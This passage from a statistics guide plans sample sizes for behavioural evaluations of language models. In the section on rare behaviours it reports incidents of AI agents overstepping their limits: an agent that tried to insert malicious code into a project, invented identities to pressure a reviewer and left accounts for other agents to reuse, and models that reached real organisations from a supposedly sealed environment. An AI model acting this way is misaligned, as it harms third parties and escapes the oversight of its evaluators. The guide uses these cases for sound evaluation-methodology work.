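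With 50 conversations per model, each model's effect also has a sampling variance of 0.0016. The study then needs seven models by the normal approximation and nine by the exact calculation, in each case one more than with unlimited conversations. The spread of the effect across models matters much more. If its standard deviation were 4 points, five models would be enough, and if it were 16 points, the study would need about 24.

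### Differences between kinds of model

Comparisons between kinds of model, such as open and closed ones, need the most models. Each model contributes one overall rate. With 50 conversations of eight prompts, that rate has a variance of 0.0105 + 0.042/50 + 0.1575/400 = 0.0117, by the three-level formula derived earlier. To detect a 10-point difference, each kind needs

M = 7.85 × 2 × 0.0117/0.10² = 18.4

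or 19 models. With unlimited conversations the variance is 0.0105 and the requirement is 17. The t correction adds one model to each figure, giving 20 and 18.

Few evaluations include 20 open and 20 closed models, and more conversations can't make up for having fewer models. With ten models of each kind and unlimited conversations, the power to detect a 10-point difference is 54%. The invented evaluation has three of each kind, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 33 points or more.

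### All the requirements together

The table also shows how the requirements change if the conversation ICC within one model differs from the assumed 0.21. The within-model variance stays at 0.1995, so a higher ICC means that more of it lies between conversations and less between prompts. Each conversation has eight prompts unless the table gives another number. In the rows that count models, the number in brackets includes the t correction, which would add only one or two units in the other rows.

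| Claim | Unit | ICC 0.21 (the example) | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.2 | ICC 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two listed models, 10 points, one prompt | Conversations per model | 314 | 314 | 314 | 314 |
| Two listed models, 10 points, eight prompts | Conversations per model | 97 | 53 | 94 | 177 |
| Two listed models, 10 points, unlimited prompts | Conversations per model | 66 | 16 | 63 | 157 |
| Two listed models, 5 points, one prompt | Conversations per model | 1,253 | 1,253 | 1,253 | 1,253 |
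| Two listed models, 5 points, eight prompts | Conversations per model | 388 | 212 | 376 | 705 |
| Two listed models, 5 points, unlimited prompts | Conversations per model | 264 | 63 | 251 | 627 |
| Two listed models, 10 points, shared scenarios | Scenarios | 58 | 44 | 57 | 83 |
| Condition varied within conversations, one listed model, 10 points | Conversations | 62 | 75 | 63 | 40 |
| Same condition, models in general, 50 conversations per model | Models | 7 (9) | 7 (9) | 7 (9) | 6 (8) |
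| Same condition, models in general, unlimited conversations | Models | 6 (8) | 6 (8) | 6 (8) | 6 (8) |
| Two kinds of model, 10 points, 50 conversations per model | Models of each kind | 19 (20) | 18 (19) | 19 (20) | 21 (22) |
| Two kinds of model, 10 points, unlimited conversations | Models of each kind | 17 (18) | 17 (18) | 17 (18) | 17 (18) |

The conversation ICC matters most for comparisons between listed models. An evaluator who plans for an ICC of 0.05 would run 53 conversations per model. If the ICC is actually 0.21, power would be 55% instead of 80%, and if it is 0.5, power would be 34%. For a condition that varies within conversations, a higher ICC helps, because more of the variance cancels. The ICC hardly affects the last four rows, where variation between models dominates.

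### Rules of thumb from multilevel research

Textbooks on multilevel regression often repeat simple rules, such as at least 30 clusters with 30 observations in each. Such rules can't guarantee adequate power, because power also depends on the size of the effect and the level at which the condition varies.

Comparing two models from the invented evaluation, with 30 conversations of 30 prompts per model, gives 43% power to detect a 10-point difference between them. If half of the prompts in each conversation are gentle and half are firm, the 900 replies from one of these models give 97% power to detect a 10-point effect of firmness. Comparing two kinds of model, with 15 models of each kind and 30 eight-prompt conversations per model, gives 66% power to detect a 10-point difference between the kinds.

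Many of the rules come from studies of whether regressions give accurate estimates and standard errors, not whether the standard errors are small enough to detect a given difference. Maas and Hox (2005), in *Sufficient Sample Sizes for Multilevel Modeling*, simulated data with different numbers of groups, group sizes and ICCs, and found that 50 groups or fewer led to biased standard errors at the group level. An evaluation with 100 eight-prompt conversations per model would be well above this threshold but would detect a 5-point difference between two models only 30% of the time.

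The textbook *Multilevel Analysis*, by Tom Snijders and Roel Bosker, bases sample-size planning on the standard error, as the calculations above do. Snijders's general guideline is that the most important sample size is the one at the level where the variable of interest varies. For a property of models, such as open weights, that is the number of models. For a condition that varies from prompt to prompt, it is the total number of prompts, provided the effect is the same in every cluster. If the effect varies between models and the claim covers models in general, the number of models again matters most.

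Crossed designs also limit power. In 2014, Westfall, Kenny and Judd analysed experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as photographs or words. They showed that as the number of people grows, power usually levels off below 100%, at a maximum that depends on the stimuli and can be low when there are few of them.

In a behavioural evaluation, models take the place of people and scenarios take the place of stimuli. Suppose an evaluator writes ten scenarios with a gentle user and ten different ones with a firm user, and runs all 20 on every model. By chance, the firm scenarios may be about harder topics. If 60% of the conversation variance is common to all models, as in the shared-scenario example, the variance between scenarios is 0.0252. The difference between the two sets has a standard error of at least √(2 × 0.0252/10) = 7.1 points, however many models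 the evaluator tests, so the power to detect a 10-point effect of firmness can't exceed 29%.

Reaching 80% power would take 40 scenarios of each kind, even with unlimited models. Writing each scenario in both a gentle and a firm version is much more efficient, because the topic's difficulty then cancels out of the comparison. The remaining variation between scenarios is in how strongly firmness matters.

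### Rare behaviours

An evaluation of a rare behaviour may find no cases, and the evaluator can then report only an upper limit on the behaviour's rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, which is close to 3/n for large n.

Suppose one model in the invented evaluation never shows a dangerous behaviour in 400 replies from 50 conversations. Treating the replies as independent gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/400, or 0.75%. But if each conversation produces the behaviour either in every reply or in none, the 400 replies amount to only 50 trials, and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%. This limit applies to the share of conversations in which the behaviour would occur at least once in eight prompts. It also holds for the rate per reply, which cannot be higher than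 the share of affected conversations.

The true limit per reply is probably between 0.75% and 5.8%. A beta-binomial model gives 1.3% if the ICC is 0.21, but this figure depends entirely on the assumed ICC because data without a single case contain no information about it. According to the *evalci* documentation, the Wilson and exact binomial intervals assume independent scores. It recommends a bootstrap over clusters for correlated scores, but with no cases this gives an interval of zero width. Counting affected conversations avoids both problems.

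The same formula shows how many conversations a useful limit requires:

| Conversations, none affected | 95% upper limit on the share affected |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the behaviour occurs in 1% of conversations, an evaluator who runs 50 has only a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, and would need to run 161 for an 80% chance. Distinguishing a model that misbehaves in 1% of conversations from one that misbehaves in 3% takes far more, about 770 conversations with each model by the normal approximation and somewhat more with an exact test.

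An upper limit on the share of all models that show a behaviour has to be calculated from the number of models tested. If six models are a random sample and none of them ever shows the behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39%.

When cases occur, they often come in groups. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents with access to the open internet tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Some took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, and most of them came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

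The run is therefore the unit to count. Ten of the 122 runs were affected, or 8.2%, with a Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give the average number of actions per run, not the probability that a run goes wrong.

Counting actions instead of runs also changes the comparison between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run out of 35. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would divide the ten affected runs at least this unevenly, gives p = 0.02. Treating the 19 actions as independent events would give p of about 0.002.

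Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. For both reasons, p = 0.02 is weaker evidence than it looks. All the runs used versions of the same challenge, so they provide little evidence of how often agents would behave this way on other tasks. AISI says it cannot yet judge how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

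A large set of runs can contain few that are relevant to the question being asked. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and gained access to real organisations. That is about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs. However, the incidents could happen only where a misconfiguration had left the environment open, so only runs with that fault are evidence of what a model does when it can reach real systems. If, say, 1,000 runs had the fault, the rate among them would be 0.3%, more than a hundred times higher.

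### Can cheap replies buy unlimited power?

Language model replies cost very little, so researchers may be tempted to compensate for a weak design by generating more of them. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims that studies using language models in place of human participants can reach "arbitrarily high power" by generating more responses.

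The proof concerns a z-test with known variance σ². If the true effect is Δ, the power with N responses is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable falls below √N × Δ/σ − 1.96. Power therefore rises towards 100% as N grows. In Yang's example, where the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, 100 human responses give 52% power and 1,000 model responses give more than 99.9%.

The calculation is correct for independent responses, but the √N comes from a standard error of σ/√N, which clustered responses do not have. The same effect can be put through the ICC of 0.21 from the invented evaluation, where 0.2 standard deviations is about 9 points:

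| Responses | Equivalent independent responses | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 from 50 conversations | 200 | 81% |
| Unlimited, from 50 conversations | 238 | 87% |
| 1,000 from 10 conversations | 46 | 27% |
| Unlimited, from 10 conversations | 48 | 28% |

With ten conversations, increasing the number of responses from 1,000 to infinity raises power by one percentage point. For a claim about models in general, unlimited responses from the six models in the invented evaluation would be equivalent to 120 independent responses. This would give 59% power by Yang's formula and 43% after the t correction.

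Collecting more replies is enough when an evaluator only wants to compare one model's responses to two particular prompts. Each fresh reply is an independent draw from that model's distribution, so with enough replies the evaluator can detect any difference between its responses to the two prompts. The conclusion applies only to that model and those prompts.

Using models in place of people adds another limit, because a model's average response may differ from the human average. Yang's procedure rules out a language model if its estimated bias is at least as large as the effect of interest, since even an infinite sample could not then detect the effect reliably.

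A smaller bias passes the check but can still cause false positives in a large enough sample. In one of Yang's worked examples, about how the framing of an issue affects political attitudes, the bias is 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model's responses have a variance of about 0.046. Suppose the bias affects responses to only one of the two framings, and people's attitudes are the same under both. With about 180,000 model responses per framing, the test would find a significant effect 80% of the time, and with more responses that rate would approach 100%.

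## How should a fixed budget be divided between the levels?

One more reply usually costs very little, but a new scenario may take an hour to write, and a new model may need its own technical set-up. The best way to divide a budget depends on these costs and on the variance components, because spending at one level does little to reduce the variance at another.

### Prompts per conversation

Suppose opening a conversation costs a and each prompt in it costs b. With C conversations of T prompts, the total cost is C(a + bT). A budget of B therefore pays for B/(a + bT) conversations, and one model's rate has

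variance = (a + bT) × [σ²(conversation) + σ²(prompt)/T] / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term that grows with T, bT × σ²(conversation), and one that shrinks with it, a × σ²(prompt)/T. The other two terms do not depend on T. The variance is smallest when the growing and shrinking terms are equal, which gives

T = √[(a/b) × σ²(prompt)/σ²(conversation)] = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Here ρ is the ICC within one model. The result does not depend on B, so a larger budget should go toward more conversations of the same length.

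In the invented evaluation, ρ is 0.21 and (1 − ρ)/ρ is 3.75. If opening a conversation costs the same as one prompt, the best conversation length is √3.75, or about 2 prompts. If opening one costs ten times as much as a prompt, the best length is √37.5, or about 6. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of one model's rate. Each column's budget would pay for 50 conversations of eight prompts.

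| Prompts per conversation | Opening costs the same as a prompt | Opening costs ten times a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Using half or twice the best number of prompts per conversation raises the standard error by only about 6%, so a rough guess at the ICC is good enough. Larger departures are expensive. Detecting a 10-point difference between two models took 97 conversations per model, each with eight prompts. If a new conversation costs as much as a prompt, 190 conversations per model with two prompts each would give the same power for about two thirds of the money.

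The best conversation length also depends on the comparison. When two models run on the same scenarios, part of the conversation variance cancels, and only the rest enters the formula. With the correlation of 0.6 assumed earlier, the best lengths rise to about 3 and 10 prompts. If a condition varies within each conversation and has the same effect in all of them, the whole conversation variance cancels, and the best length under the formula is the longest possible.

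The formula assumes that all turns of a conversation are equally correlated. Carry-over between neighboring turns breaks this assumption and can make the best conversation length shorter or longer. Suppose the within-conversation part of the score has a lag-1 correlation of 0.5. If opening a conversation costs the same as adding a prompt, the best length falls from 2 prompts to 1, because the second reply adds little information to the first. If opening a conversation costs ten times as much as adding a prompt, the best length rises from 6 prompts to 8, because only distant turns add much information.

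The formula also assumes that every prompt costs the same, but later prompts cost more because the model has to process the whole conversation so far before each reply. If the price rises with each prompt by 10% of the first prompt's price, the best conversation length falls from 6 prompts to 5. If each increase is 50% instead, it falls to 3. Some services charge less for text the model has already processed, which weakens this effect.

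Conversations also need to be long enough for the behavior being measured to appear. If a model gives up a correct answer only after the fifth challenge, two-prompt conversations will miss this, however precisely the evaluator measures how often it gives up correct answers.

### Conversations per model

For a claim about models in general, the same reasoning applies one level up. The best number of conversations per model is

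√[(cost of adding a model ÷ cost of a conversation) × (variance of a conversation's average ÷ variance between models)]

Suppose adding a model costs as much as 1,000 prompts, and an eight-prompt conversation costs as much as 18 prompts. The variance of one conversation's average is 0.0617 and the variance between models is 0.0105, so about 18 conversations per model is best. The invented evaluation has six models with 50 conversations each. The same money could cover eight models with 23 conversations each. The standard error would fall from 4.4 to 4.1 points. The 95% interval would shrink from about ±11.4 to ±9.6 points, partly because eight models leave more degrees of freedom.

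### Repeats or new prompts

An evaluator using single prompts has to choose between adding new prompts and repeating old ones. Miller calculates the benefit of repeats when scores are 0 or 1 and the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance between prompts is then 1/12, and the average variance from chance in a single reply's score is 1/6. Using K times as many prompts divides both variances by K, but repeating each prompt K times divides only the 1/6, so the variance of the mean becomes (1 + 2/K)/3 times what it was with one reply per prompt.

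| Replies, compared with one per prompt | Variance removed by repeats | Variance removed by new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 33% | 50% |
| 4 times as many | 50% | 75% |
| 6 times as many | 56% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 100% |

The limit of two thirds depends on the assumed spread of success rates across prompts. In Lamberti's programming tasks, a model usually solved a task in every run or in none, so repeats could remove very little of the variance. If every prompt had the same success rate, repeating a prompt would reduce the variance as much as adding a new one.

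Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, prove that one reply per prompt is best when new prompts are free. With R replies in total and K per prompt, there are R/K prompts, and the variance of the average is

(K × V(between) + V(within)) / R

Only the first term depends on K, so the variance is smallest at K = 1 unless prompts do not differ at all. Oyama and colleagues derive this for a measure of the distance between two models, but the algebra holds for any average over independent prompts. With Miller's variances and 1,000 replies in total, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 prompts answered once and 3.2 points for 100 prompts answered ten times.

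New prompts usually cost money if a person has to write them. The cost formula then applies again, with the prompt as the cluster and the repeat as the observation. If writing a prompt costs as much as 50 replies, Miller's variances give √(50 × 2) = 10 repeats per prompt.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeats. In a true/false test, a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time at the normal temperature would always answer it correctly at zero, and one at 40% would always fail. This removes the chance variation but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single reply at the normal temperature, so the change doesn't reduce the total, and repeats no longer can. It may also alter the model's behaviour. When the score depends on one word, the evaluator can instead read the probability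 the model assigns to that word, which removes the chance variation completely, but few behavioural tests have such short answers.

### When repeats are still needed

Repeats are useful when the evaluator has run out of prompts, or when the claim covers only a fixed list of prompts. They are also the only way to learn how a model behaves on one particular prompt. Suppose a model helps with 1% of 100 harmful requests on average. It might help with each request 1% of the time, or it might always help with one request and never with the others. An evaluator who samples one reply per request cannot tell these cases apart, yet they call for different remedies. In the first case, a user who sends any of the requests 100 times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. In the second, only one request is dangerous, but a user who sends it gets help on the first try.

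Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use repeats to estimate a separate success rate for every prompt. They then calculate the lowest rate on the benchmark or the number of prompts with rates above a chosen threshold, such as 95%. A developer who needs an agent to complete a task reliably may care more about either of these measures than about the average.

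Repeats also have to be newly generated replies. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent repeated requests to models through a gateway that stored earlier responses. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, so chance variation appeared to be zero. Anand found the problem because the log recorded an identifier for every response.

### Generalizability theory

Real evaluations have more sources of variation than conversations and prompts. For example, a judge model may be strict or lenient, and its instructions can be worded in several ways. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests, handles any number of such sources in two steps. A generalizability study estimates the variance component of each source and of their combinations. A decision study then divides each component by the number of units in a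 proposed design to project the design's error before anyone runs it. The three-level formula for models, conversations and prompts is a simple decision study.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, applies the theory to language models. For N items, V wordings, J judges and R repeats at one temperature, the main part of its formula is

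σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NJ) + σ²(wording × judge)/(VJ) + σ²(remainder)/(NVJ) + σ²(repeat)/(NVJR)

Adding items reduces only the terms that contain N. Messing shows this with pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, which three judge models scored under five wordings of the instructions. With one judge and one wording, an ordinary 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often at 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time at 2,000, because it had narrowed around a value specific to that judge and wording.

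In Messing's safety example, a behavioural test, three judges assessed 141 replies from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests, and rated 94% of them safe. Differences between judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the overall rate, disagreements between judges about particular replies 16.7%, and differences between replies within a hazard category 20.8%. The wording of the instructions alone and repeats each contributed less than 0.5%.

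Using three judges with three wordings each, instead of one judge and one wording, would lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On the same budget, using fewer items to pay for more judges would lower the standard error by 9%. The estimate of the variance between judges is very uncertain, because it comes from only three judges. Messing's intervals are also meant to cover new judges, so they are too wide for a claim about these three judges' verdicts.

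The best use of money was different on MMLU, a capability benchmark of multiple-choice questions that needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and wordings for 2.7%. Messing compared three ways of spending the same number of calls on a pool of 200 questions:

- Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the design chosen by the decision study.
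- Asking as many questions as possible once each worked well until the pool ran out, after which the error stopped falling.
- The decision study also began with new questions, then spent the rest of the budget on new wordings. At larger budgets, its error was half that of asking each question once.

The halved error must be for accuracy on those 200 questions, because extra wordings could not halve the error for new questions when most of the variance comes from differences between questions.

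The result for wordings also depends on which wordings the study includes. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the replies to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

### Judges who favour particular models

A judge who is equally strict with every model changes their rates but not the differences between them. A judge distorts comparisons only when they favour some models over others, which appears in the data as a model-by-judge interaction. Anand's study centres on this interaction, which Messing's analysis does not include.

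Anand collected 350,000 judgements of 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored their answers from 0 to 5 on four sets of questions. The variance of a system's score, leaving out whatever affects all systems equally, is

σ²(system × item)/n(items) + σ²(system × judge)/n(judges) + smaller terms

The second term does not contain the number of items. If a judge gives one model a bonus of 0.3 points, more items only measure that bonus more precisely. With one judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between systems, can rise no higher than

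σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

On items from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.60 for the panel of nine judges, which included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge from a different provider. For the six current judges, the ceiling was 0.80, and the other three sets of items had ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on which judges an evaluator considers. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of open-ended questions, one judge from the panel of nine needed 153 items to match two judges with 30.

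Anand gives 0.63 points as the smallest detectable difference on MT-Bench with 30 items and one judge. This is 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would be significant only about half the time. For 80% power, the difference would have to be about 0.90 points. Among 60 improvements that Anand found in published papers, the median was 0.28 points.

When judges instead chose the better of two answers and saw each pair in both orders, the ceiling rose to 0.99 and one judge was enough. Both orders are needed because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Pairwise comparison suits questions about which model is better, but not how often a model misbehaves.

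These tests measure answer quality, but the same arithmetic applies when a judge scores conversations for misbehaviour. Suppose one judge scores two models in the invented evaluation, and judges' favouritism towards any one model has a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between the models then has a standard error of 6.5 points instead of 5.0. Having two more judges score the same conversations would lower it to 5.5. Doubling the number of conversations would do the same, but with a single judge, no number of conversations could lower it below 4.2.

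### High reliability with low power

A design can have a high reliability coefficient and still have too few repeats. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) studies how many times to repeat a question when counting the brands that models recommend. Three models answered 250 questions five times each. The reliability of a five-run average was 0.96, and that of a single run was 0.84. Yet five runs per condition gave a power of only 0.15 to 0.19 for detecting a large effect in one model's answers to one prompt.

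Both results can be correct because they compare the same noise with different things. Reliability compares it with the differences between questions, which were large because some questions lead to many brands and others to none. On the log scale used in the analysis, the combinations of model and question had a standard deviation of 0.64, while a five-run average had a standard error of only 0.13, so five runs were plenty for telling the questions apart.

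Power depends on how large the difference between two conditions is relative to the noise. A "large" effect here means that, ignoring ties, a random answer from one condition mentions more brands than a random answer from the other about 74% of the time. For normally distributed scores with the same noise, that is a difference of about 0.25. With five runs per condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.18, so the effect is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The rank-based test that Żatuchin used is also conservative in such small samples. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs per condition.

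The reliability of 0.96 does not hold for other sets of questions. When Gemini answered five versions of one question about gifts ten times each, the five-run reliability was 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. It was low because the five versions hardly differed, while the noise was about the same as before. Żatuchin has withdrawn the fixed numbers of runs that an earlier version of the paper recommended, after finding that they came from synthetic data. The corrected version recommends a pilot and 4 × (variance between runs ÷ variance between questions) runs for a reliability of 0.80. This rule suits an evaluator who wants to rank prompts, but one who wants to detect an effect has to set the number of runs with a power calculation.

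The data cover only brand recommendations, and all of them come from Żatuchin's research group, which has ties to a company that sells such audits. The distinction between reliability and power holds for any repeated measurement.

### Spending more where the uncertainty is

The designs so far treat all prompts and conversations alike, but the evaluator can sample more heavily from the kinds of scenario that give more variable results. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the best number of observations from each group is proportional to the group's share of the population times its standard deviation. If the cost per observation differs between groups, the evaluator also divides by the square root of that cost.

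Suppose half of all scenarios are about arithmetic and half about politics, and conversation averages have a standard deviation of 10 points in arithmetic and 40 in politics. With 50 conversations on each topic, the overall rate has a standard error of 2.9 points. Neyman allocation puts 20 conversations on arithmetic and 80 on politics, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points. Equal allocation would need 136 conversations to match that. The evaluator still has to give each topic a weight of one half when averaging, because pooling the 100 conversations would over-represent politics.

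For independent yes/no scores, the saving from unequal allocation is usually small. The standard deviation is 50 points at a rate of 50% and 40 points at 20% or 80%, so the groups' rates have to differ a great deal for it to help much. Neyman allocation also needs standard deviations estimated from earlier data. A topic with no misbehaviour in a small pilot would have an estimated standard deviation of zero and get no further conversations, so every topic should get a minimum number.

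Kher and colleagues go further and choose each prompt in the light of all the replies so far. Their goal is to count the prompts on which a system's success rate exceeds a threshold. The procedure is:

1. Start with a prior distribution for the success rate of every prompt.
2. For each prompt, calculate how much one more reply would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the count.
3. Send the prompt with the largest expected reduction, score the reply and update that prompt's distribution.
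4. Repeat until the count is certain enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and all success rates are equally likely at the start. After five successes in five attempts, the probability that a prompt's success rate exceeds the threshold is 98%. After three successes in five, it is only 66%, so another attempt is far more useful on the second prompt than on the first.

In experiments, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer replies than equal allocation on two benchmarks for AI agents and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. It saved almost nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them in the same way. JailbreakBench was the only one of the four benchmarks that tested misbehaviour, so the larger savings may not carry over to safety evaluations. The savings apply to a count on a fixed list of prompts, not to the average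 rate or to new prompts. To estimate the average rate from these data, an evaluator must first calculate a rate for each prompt, because borderline prompts are overrepresented in the pooled replies. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid for these data because they assume a sample size fixed in advance.

Another adaptive method chooses questions by their difficulty, as some school tests do. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, tried it with seven small open models on eight capability tasks. It distinguished some models that average accuracy could not, and used fewer questions. However, it requires earlier data on the difficulty of every question, and it estimates underlying ability, not a rate. For example, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower ability score on the one with easier questions. To report how often a model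 misbehaves, an evaluator would still have to convert the ability score into a rate for a defined set of prompts.

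## How can the variances be known before the evaluation is run?

The sample sizes and budgets in the last two sections depend on variances assumed for the invented example. A real evaluator has to estimate them from earlier results or from a pilot, a small trial run of the evaluation. Either estimate can be wrong, because variances differ between models and tasks, and estimates from small samples are imprecise.

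### Predicting precision from earlier data

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well such data predict the precision of a later evaluation. Using capability benchmarks in which several problems share a source, Qiu varied the number of sources while keeping the total number of problems fixed.

GSM-Symbolic contains school maths problems generated from templates, with several variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and found that one small model's score had a standard deviation across sets of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the model's success rates, so further variants of a template added little information.

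The templates derive from 100 original questions. Qiu used problems based on 15 of these questions as a pilot, which gave an ICC of 0.74. From the pilot, Qiu predicted that using ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. On problems from the other 85 questions, the measured ratio was 3.52. Both ratios are medians over 20 random splits of the questions. In individual splits, the prediction ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high.

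SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Developers have published which tasks their systems solved, so a pilot needs no new runs. Qiu used ten randomly chosen submissions to predict the precision of 40-task evaluations for 119 others. The predictions were within 3% of the median measured ratio when the tasks came from two, four or eight repositories, and about 7% too high when they came from one. For two repositories, three earlier submissions predicted the ratio nearly as well as ten did. This test was easier than GSM-Symbolic in one respect, because all submissions attempted the same 500 tasks and the prediction did not have to carry over to new repositories, only to new systems.

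### The finite-population correction

The textbook prediction for the ratio of the standard deviations is the square root of the design effect, √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. It assumes an unlimited supply of sources, but benchmarks have a limited number. If a benchmark has T sources and the evaluator draws t of them without replacement, then

variance from sources = (1 − t/T) × σ²(source)/t

The factor 1 − t/T is the finite-population correction, used earlier for six models drawn from a list of 20. If an evaluator draws ten of a suite's 12 scenarios, the variance from scenarios is only a sixth of its usual size, because any two such draws share most of their scenarios. The table shows how the correction changed Qiu's predictions.

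| Design | Textbook formula | Sampling formula without the correction | Sampling formula with it | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 templates × 2 problems | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 repositories × 5 tasks | 1.07 | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
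| SWE-bench, 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

On GSM-Symbolic, leaving out the correction made the predictions 13% to 21% too low. The comparison design with 100 templates used 30 of the 40 available templates at one difficulty level and 40 of 85 at another, so its score varied less than the textbook formula predicts. The ten-template design used only three or four templates per level, so the correction made little difference there.

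On SWE-bench, leaving out the correction made the predictions 25% to 35% too high, because the concentrated designs drew a large share of the eligible repositories. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, and drawing eight of them multiplies the variance from repositories by 0.2. With eight repositories, the score varied slightly less than with 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500. For two or more repositories, the textbook formula was more accurate than the uncorrected sampling formula, probably because two of its errors partly cancelled. The textbook formula also doesn't account for Qiu drawing small repositories as often as large ones.

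As with models, the correction is appropriate only for claims about the existing scenarios, not for claims about scenarios in general.

### Borrowing an ICC for the error bars

A pilot ICC can also be used after the evaluation to correct the ordinary standard error for clustering. For 100 problems from ten GSM-Symbolic templates, the ordinary standard error is about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. The correct factor is 2.77 rather than 3.49 because the ordinary standard error is already calculated as if the supply of problems were unlimited.

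With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the whole test pool only 54% of the time. Widening the intervals in this way raised coverage to 93% to 98% for the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench.

Qiu also tried a cluster bootstrap, which uses only the evaluated problems. Its coverage was 85% with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and 0% with one. Bootstraps fail with few clusters, and with only one repository every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Qiu did not compare the widened intervals with the corrected methods from the earlier section, such as CR2. Those might do better with ten templates, but no method can estimate the variation between repositories from one repository.

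### Where the predictions failed

The method worked less well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The pilot ICC ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 across splits, and the widened intervals had only 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten. A behavioural score such as "the model misbehaved at least once in this conversation" has the same form, so a borrowed ICC may be unreliable for it too.

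ICCs also differ between systems. On SWE-bench, most submissions had an ICC between 0.007 and 0.073. With 20 tasks from each repository, an ICC of 0.007 makes the standard deviation 1.06 times as large as it would be without clustering, and an ICC of 0.073 makes it 1.54 times as large. The ten earlier submissions therefore predicted the precision of a typical new system, but not of every one. An evaluator can plan with the typical ICC and recalculate it from the new results.

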